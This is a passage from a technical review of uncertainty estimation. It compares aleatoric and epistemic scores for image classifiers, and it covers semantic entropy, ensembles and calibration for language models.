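They take this as a failure to separate noise from ignorance. They accept that some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and networks therefore know less about them. To estimate how much, they correlated annotators' disagreement about each image with the models' epistemic estimates, and found at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score, which detects corrupted images but is almost unrelated to annotators' disagreement, and an ordinary network's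 uncertainty, which does reflect that disagreement.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too. They report a correlation of 0.87 between true noise and true regret on CIFAR-10H, which is as high as many of the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues regard as failures. If a network errs mostly on ambiguous images, accurate estimates of noise and regret should rise and fall together.

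True noise and true ignorance may be more closely related than the estimate of 0.45 suggests. That figure compares true noise with an estimate of ignorance, and errors in the estimate would lower the correlation. Most methods' own best estimates of noise had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the annotators' disagreement, and 0.45 is close to the highest correlation that any of these scores achieved.

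A low correlation between a method's two uncertainty estimates doesn't guarantee that they are good, since even a random number would be uncorrelated with entropy. Among Paplhám and colleagues' methods, the evidential network was the best at finding regret under log loss, although its two estimates had a correlation of 0.999. NatPN, which also predicts a Dirichlet distribution, was the worst, with a correlation of −0.63.

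But Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion holds in the few cases where the data allow a test. On Pig and Treeversity#6, two DCIC datasets, expected loss and regret ranked the images clearly differently once the networks had learned from the full spread of labels. A method that separated noise from regret should have gained from combining its two estimates, since the theorem shows that the best score is a weighted sum. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method was from the best possible trade-offs, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is random. Compared with a method's best single estimate, the best weighted sum of its two estimates reduced the median distance by only 4% on Pig, to 0.40, and 9% on Treeversity#6, to 0.28. So the methods mostly failed to separate noise from regret on these two datasets, although a high correlation alone doesn't prove such a failure.

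The two groups also mean different things by ignorance. Mucsányi and colleagues judge an epistemic score by whether it detects corrupted images, while Paplhám and colleagues judge it by whether it finds regret. The Mahalanobis score could be excellent at detecting corrupted images and useless for finding regret. It ranked mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs so badly that Mucsányi and colleagues describe it as unable to tell them apart.

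Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a third reading. Average entropy is an estimate, made from limited data, of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. With little training data, this estimate can be badly wrong, and the lack of data affects both the "aleatoric" term and the epistemic one. This fits the fall in average entropy that Wimmer and colleagues saw as their training set grew. On this account, the correlation comes partly from estimation error, which would shrink with more data.

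### A benchmark that covers all three tasks

None of these benchmarks covers all three tasks. Paplhám and colleagues leave out calibration, as do the main tests in *probly*, and Mucsányi and colleagues leave out active learning. An older study, *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), covers all three. It evaluates large pretrained models on 40 datasets of images and text, with ten types of task that include calibration, active learning and the detection of inputs from new classes.

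Plex is a method for making such models more reliable that combines BatchEnsemble with a modified last layer, which represents either noise in the labels or distance from the training data. Tran and colleagues compared it with ordinary models, full ensembles and partial versions of Plex. A version of Plex had the best average rank over 139 measurements on images. This is evidence for consistency, since one method did well across a broad set of tasks without being adjusted for each one.

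Tran and colleagues also asked whether they could predict success on all the tasks from one number, each model's loss on the large general image collection it was first trained on. This pretraining loss correlated closely with later results on most tasks. The correlation was 0.99 for detecting new classes, which led them to suggest that good prediction may matter more for this task than good uncertainty estimates. Calibration had a much weaker relation to the pretraining loss, and they point out that a model can be calibrated without predicting well.

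Much of this consistency arises because the models differed in overall quality, and a better model tends to do better on most tasks. The models ranged from about 22 million to 325 million parameters and were trained on different amounts of data. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.957 for the small version of Plex to 0.988 for the large one. Among the large models with the same pretraining data, it ranged only from 0.979 to 0.988, whichever uncertainty method they used. The study is therefore more useful for choosing a model than for choosing an uncertainty method for a given model.

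Even so, some models that did better on one task did worse on another. Pretraining on the largest collection gave consistently better calibration than pretraining on a smaller one, but it made the models worse at telling ImageNet photographs from scenes, with an AUROC of 0.831 instead of 0.842 for Plex. The large version of Plex was also worse than the small one at ranking its own mistakes on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.892 compared with 0.936. The large model was right on more than 99% of the test images, and its few remaining mistakes may be the hardest to recognise.

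*Plex* doesn't compare entropy with mutual information across the tasks, so it can't show which is better. For images, it uses the top probability to detect new classes and margin sampling to choose examples to label. Both scores are computed from the averaged prediction, so a model could succeed on every task even if the disagreement among its ensemble members were uninformative.

### Starting from the decision

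Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that much of this confusion comes from using two words for too many quantities. Researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean feature density, parameter entropy, disagreement between models and the improvement that more data would bring. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting with the decision that the uncertainty should inform.

Suppose someone must choose an action without knowing some quantity z, and loses ℓ(a, z) by choosing action a. Given a model's beliefs p about z, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. The uncertainty in those beliefs is the expected loss that remains even with that action:

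h(p) = minimum over a of the expected value of ℓ(a, z), with z drawn from p.

Suppose p is the distribution that represents someone's beliefs about a quantity. Under squared error, the best single-number prediction is the mean of p, and the remaining expected loss is the variance of p. Under log loss, the best distribution to predict is p itself, and the remaining expected loss is the entropy of p. Two people with the same beliefs but different losses should therefore use different measures of uncertainty, as Hofman and colleagues also argue.

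The losses from different mistakes can also be unequal. Suppose that failing to treat a disease has a loss of 10 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 10p without treatment and 1 − p with it. The uncertainty is the smaller of the two, which is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/11, whereas entropy is highest at p = 1/2. A clinic that used entropy to choose patients for a second opinion would start with those near 50%, whom it should treat anyway, rather than those near 9%, for whom the decision is hardest.

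To find out how much of the uncertainty is reducible, Bickford Smith and colleagues compare h before and after the model learns from new data, averaged over the data it might receive. The answer depends on the loss, the learning procedure and how the data are collected. This agrees with Young's point that no uncertainty is reducible in itself. It also helps explain the poor agreement between OOD detection and the other tasks, since detection requires deciding whether an input is out of distribution, while the model's beliefs are about the input's class.

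The argument has practical limits. A company that releases a model may not know what decisions its users will make, and Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that the right loss can be hard to specify. Even when the decision is known, the estimate may still be poor. In theory, mutual information is the right score for regret under log loss, but predictive entropy detected regret better in Paplhám and colleagues' tests.

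By contrast, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD chose better examples than predictive entropy in active learning, but that predictive entropy tended to be better in the same settings at estimating how far the model's uncertainty would fall after unlimited data. Many researchers take mutual information to measure this long-run fall. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that BALD succeeds because it estimates how much the next label will reveal about the parameters. In two small simulations where they could calculate both quantities exactly, mutual information was closer to this short-run gain than to the long-run fall in entropy. Active learning depends on the short-run gain because the learner retrains after each batch and then chooses again.

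## The same scores applied to language models

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with separate probabilities, so entropy computed over strings can be high even when every likely answer means the same thing. Few groups can afford to train an ensemble of five or ten large models, so researchers usually sample one model repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary.

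### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which treats each meaning as a class. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied it to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
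2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model judges whether one answer implies the other, given the question, and two answers belong together if the implication holds in both directions.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, and compute the entropy of the shares.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy, computed over these three meanings, is 0.898 nats. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over distinct strings would be 2.303 nats. It would still be 2.303 nats if all ten meant Canberra, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

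If the model's token probabilities are available, we can add up the probabilities of the strings in each group instead of counting answers. Long strings have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log probability over the tokens, though they acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. Counting answers worked about as well.

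An answer with a probability of 5% is plausible, but ten samples miss it about 60% of the time. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that searches for such answers deliberately. It finds the words in a first answer that matter most to its meaning, substitutes likely replacements and lets the model continue from there. This produces unusual answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so the method weights each answer by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the search. It detected wrong answers better than ordinary sampling on several question-answering tasks.

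The score also depends on how the judge groups answers by meaning. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, one model gave the launch date of a television service once as 1998 and twice as 1 October 1998. The judge put the year and the full date in separate groups, so the count-based entropy is 0.637 nats even though the three answers don't conflict.

Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, their entropy is 0.325 nats, but at 0.7 it falls to 0.173. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice example in which Qwen 0.5B answered D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, with an entropy of 1.922 bits (1.332 nats). If D had a probability close to 1, three of the five samples would almost never be other letters. The samples must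 have come from a less concentrated distribution than the one used to calculate the token entropy, so the example doesn't cleanly compare the two measures.

### Total uncertainty, but only one model's

With a single model, predictive entropy and average entropy are equal, so the mutual information is zero. A model's answers may vary because the question has several right answers or because the model never learned the fact. Semantic entropy rises in both cases, so *probly* classes it as total uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

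Aichberger and colleagues instead call semantic entropy aleatoric. They use the decomposition in which one chosen model makes the prediction, so the epistemic term requires comparing that model with other plausible ones. Whichever label is used, semantic entropy contains no information about what those other models would answer.

If the model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a similar case, in which five samples repeat the same wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to detect such errors, because a model that has learned a common misconception isn't answering arbitrarily.

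*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, mean semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and it distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers on the model's internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92, but training them requires answers labeled right or wrong. *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that most uncertainty methods for language models only cluster outputs, and so measure consistency instead of correctness.

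Consistency can still help detect errors if a model's wrong answers often vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of tasks and models, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True), which shows a model its own answer and uses the probability the model assigns to "true".

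That result may not carry over to later models. Grünefeld and colleagues tested four models, including Phi-4 from late 2024. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on TruthfulQA. P(True) reached 0.69 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 on TruthfulQA. The two studies differ in more than their models, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

### Adding other models

The most direct way to obtain a mutual-information term is to sample answers from several language models and group the pooled answers by meaning. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) does this for computer programs. It averages the models' probabilities for each group and takes the entropy of the result. As in the usual identity for classes, this entropy equals the models' average semantic entropy plus their disagreement, which is the mutual-information term.

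If one model always answers "Sydney" and another always answers "Canberra", each has a semantic entropy of zero, but their disagreement is 0.693 nats. A second model can therefore reveal a confident error that resampling the first would miss, but not if both always answer "Sydney".

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines one model's entropy with its semantic divergence from other models, using only their text outputs. Across a range of models and datasets, the combination did better than scores based on one model's consistency. According to the paper, models with similar training data may share errors, and models can also disagree because a question has several correct answers.

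The language models in such an ensemble have different training data and abilities, so unlike ten image classifiers trained on the same photographs, they aren't a sample of the models that are plausible given one dataset. When a weak model disagrees with a strong one, that may indicate an error mainly because the strong one tends to be right. The gain then comes from consulting a better model, so it is weak evidence for the mutual information formula itself.

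An ensemble takes less compute if it keeps one model's weights fixed and trains several adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Adapters can change more of a network's behaviour than the new last layers in the shared-body ensemble of image classifiers can, but the members still share almost everything that the base model learned, including its mistakes.

### Asking again

In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to estimate mutual information from one model. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts it to code and describes the procedure. We sample some answers, add one of them to the original prompt and ask the question again. The model's probabilities for its second answer, given the first, yield an approximate joint distribution of the two answers. We then group answers with the same meaning and compute the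 mutual information between the first answer and the second.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives each a probability of 50%. If both are valid and the model has learned this, putting one in the prompt shouldn't change the probability of the other, so the mutual information between the first and second answers is zero. If the model is guessing, putting either answer in the prompt may make the model more likely to repeat it. If the probability of repeating it is 90%, the mutual information is 0.368 nats.

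The calculation resembles the pair predictions of Johnson and colleagues, but they trained their network on pairs of independent human labels, and a language model has had no such training. It may repeat the answer added to the prompt even when it has learned the fact well, or ignore that answer when it hasn't. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) doubt the method's central assumption for this reason in *The Illusion of Certainty*, citing research on how models behave when a prompt contradicts what they have learned.

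### Clarifying the question

Another approach is to generate clarified versions of the question, sample answers to each, and compare the entropy of all the answers together with the average entropy of the answers to each version. For example, someone who asks when a country last won the World Cup could mean the men's team or the women's. If the model always gives one year for the men and another for the women, clarification reduces the entropy from 0.693 nats to zero, so all the uncertainty came from the ambiguous question. If it gives each year half the time for both teams, the entropy stays at 0.693 nats after clarification.

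The terms of the identity swap meanings here. Disagreement between clarifications measures ambiguity, which is aleatoric uncertainty, while the average entropy that remains counts as epistemic uncertainty. *probly* implements this method for semantic entropy.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a language model to judge, from ten answers to each question, whether the uncertainty came from ambiguity, gaps in knowledge or both. Clarification reduced uncertainty most for the questions it had labelled ambiguous and least for those it had attributed to gaps in knowledge.

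However, Tomov and colleagues point out that clarification doesn't help with questions that are clear but have several answers. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" may have several plausible answers however carefully we phrase it. The entropy that remains after clarification would count as ignorance, even if the model had learned all of those answers.

### Gradients

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid repeated sampling and extra models by measuring how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in the weights. The gradient lists the rate at which the average token probability changes with each weight. If every weight is equally uncertain and the uncertainties are independent, the variance of the prediction is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Computing the gradient takes one extra pass through the network, which made the method 46 to 107 times faster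 than the sampling methods they compared it with.

Its epistemic score predicted wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. The aleatoric score, which averages p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens, reached 0.60 on both. Combining the two gave 0.61 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on TruthfulQA. The combination was the best score on TruthfulQA, but P(True) was best on TriviaQA, so the ranking of the scores changed between datasets even though the task was the same.

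### Questions with several valid answers

Most tests of these scores use questions with one right answer, but Tomov and colleagues used questions with several. They adapted 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two existing datasets, and estimated the probability of each answer by counting how often Wikipedia supports it. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

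They define a model's true epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from these probabilities to the model's own, which is the model's regret under log loss. The table shows the probability that a score correctly ranks a pair of questions by this divergence, where 0.5 is chance. Ranges cover the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, all released in 2024 or early 2025. For mutual information, the three models formed an ensemble.

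| Score | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA, several | AmbigQA, several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

All four scores did much worse on questions with several correct answers, and mutual information was no better than chance on MAQA. Repeated prompting, which was designed for such questions, did no better than semantic entropy.

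The good results on TriviaQA are partly due to the test's design. When only one answer is right, the divergence is minus the log of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't give the right answer a high probability, so high entropy guarantees high regret. Low entropy usually goes with low regret, as long as the model is rarely confident and wrong. This may be why semantic entropy looks so much better here than in Grünefeld and colleagues' test, which measured only whether an answer was right.

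The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several valid answers. As with the X-rays of patients who might need a cast, a prediction of 50% for each of two drugs may be exactly right or may reflect ignorance, and no formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish between these cases.

Tomov and colleagues extend this argument to mutual information. If each of three models is certain of a different answer, and all three answers are actually equally likely, mutual information is at its maximum even though the averaged prediction is exactly right. This example proves that high mutual information can be wrong on a given question, but not that it must be wrong on average. An ensemble with higher-order calibration would have the right mutual information over groups of such questions. The chance-level result on MAQA is therefore stronger evidence against the ensemble tested than the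 proof is against ensembles in general.

Divergence from the Wikipedia probabilities may not be the right target for these scores. A model that answers "heat" 90% of the time, and "fuel" and "oxygen" 5% each, always gives a correct answer about the fire triangle, yet its divergence is 0.89 nats. That divergence doesn't matter to someone who wants one correct answer. Tomov and colleagues got similar probabilities from two other text collections, and allowing for error in the counts made the scores perform even worse, but neither check addresses this objection.

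Two later papers test whether the scores predict errors and also find problems. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that mutual information predicts errors very poorly, especially on AmbigQA. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that ambiguity can distort scores in either direction. When a question has several valid answers, each one gets a smaller share of the probability, so correct answers look uncertain. When a question leaves out necessary details, models tend to pick one interpretation and answer confidently, so uncertainty looks low. Requests for clarification were very rare.

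### Choosing preference pairs and training examples

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Choosing the better of two responses is a two-class problem, so entropy, margin and least-confidence sampling all select the pairs with the closest scores for labelling. Mutual information requires several reward models and favours pairs on which their predictions disagree. If every reward model gives each of two jokes an even chance of being preferred, people's tastes may differ, and another label will add little information.

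Mutual information should suit reward models because human preferences are noisy, but only if the models' predictions differ most where they are likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble whose members differed in the starting weights of their last layer. Choosing pairs by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, and the members' disagreement was only weakly related to their error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

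Redundancy is a problem here too. Melo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found that choosing pairs by epistemic uncertainty alone led to redundant ones. They added a term that favours varied prompts, and their learner then needed fewer labels on two preference datasets. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but neither problem is specific to those models.

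Semantic entropy has two drawbacks as an acquisition score for fine-tuning on written answers. A request for a poem has many good answers, so its semantic entropy is close to the maximum whether or not the model writes well. A question about the capital of Australia gets the lowest possible score if the model always answers "Sydney", although a corrected answer would be useful training data. Measuring disagreement with another model could find this error, but it would also rank the poem request highly.

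### Detecting unfamiliar prompts

Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to say which prompts are out of distribution for a language model. Tomov and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. The task is clearer for a company's banking assistant, because the company can collect examples of the questions it expects. A detector can then check whether a prompt is of the expected kind, regardless of how well the model can answer it.

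Semantic entropy can help detect unfamiliar inputs when the unfamiliar part is a fact. When asked about an obscure protein called STARD10, LLaMA 2 gave several incompatible accounts of the protein's function, which semantic entropy correctly flagged. But as with images, entropy is computed from the answers, which don't determine whether an input is out of distribution. A banking assistant asked for the capital of France would answer "Paris" every time, so its semantic entropy would be zero even though the question has nothing to do with banking, while an ordinary request to draft a friendly letter could have high semantic entropy.

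Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that the model's output probabilities were unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation. They therefore measured distances between the internal features of new texts and those of familiar ones. Their finding agrees with the image results in which feature distance detected unfamiliar inputs well but predicted mistakes poorly.

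Grünefeld and colleagues object to using such detection tests to judge epistemic scores at all. When an input is far from all the training data but also far from the boundary between classes, a linear classifier can predict its class confidently under every plausible setting of the weights. Low epistemic uncertainty is then correct, even though the input is unfamiliar.

Semantic entropy has an advantage over trained detectors in detecting errors on unfamiliar prompts. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict errors from a model's internal features, but it got worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no examples of right and wrong answers, and it did better than the classifier on both familiar and new kinds of question.

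### Calibrating answers and stated confidence

A language model can provide a confidence in at least three ways: the probability it assigns to its answer, the share of its samples that agree with that answer, or a percentage it states in words. Expected calibration error can compare any of these with accuracy. Semantic entropy has no corresponding error rate, for the same reason that ordinary entropy has none.

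The share of samples is a rough estimate. If six of ten answers mean Canberra, the standard error of the 60% is about 15 percentage points. When a question has several valid answers, the share can also be much lower than the probability of being right. If a model splits its answers evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen, each gets a confidence of 33%, even though all three are correct.

Reinforcement learning can damage the calibration of answer probabilities, because rewarding only correct answers favours certainty. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 40%, and that on similar questions, answers with these probabilities are right 60% and 40% of the time. Sampling in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always giving the more probable answer earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, while its accuracy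 stays at 60%. Semantic entropy falls from 0.673 nats towards zero, which would make it worse at detecting errors. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the original model.

OpenAI reported a similar drop in calibration in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training, which included reinforcement learning, to 0.074 afterwards. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result doesn't show how well current models are calibrated.

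Tomov and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison of how well semantic entropy ranks regret on TriviaQA. Its score fell from 0.91 for the original Gemma model to 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version, and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama. Instruction tuning can include several kinds of training, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the two declines. Mutual information across the three models ranked regret slightly better after tuning, rising from 0.85 to 0.87, perhaps because different models can still disagree after each has become more certain.

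One remedy is to reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from its reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². An answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 with a stated confidence of 60%, but only 0.20 with 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

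Log loss would be a poor substitute in this reward. The same answer with a calibrated confidence of 60% would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% would earn zero. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with bounded losses. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on types of question absent from training.

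This training calibrates the model's stated confidence, not the spread of its sampled answers. A model could answer "Canberra" every time and state a well-calibrated confidence of 60%, but its semantic entropy would be zero. The stated confidence may therefore help in deciding when to trust an answer even when entropy computed from samples does not.

### One score across the tasks

None of these language-model studies tests the same score on all three tasks: choosing training data, detecting unfamiliar prompts and calibration. They therefore don't show whether a score that performs best on one task also performs best on the others. *probly* demonstrates its methods on language models but leaves them out of its benchmark, and *Plex* includes text but doesn't compare entropy with mutual information.
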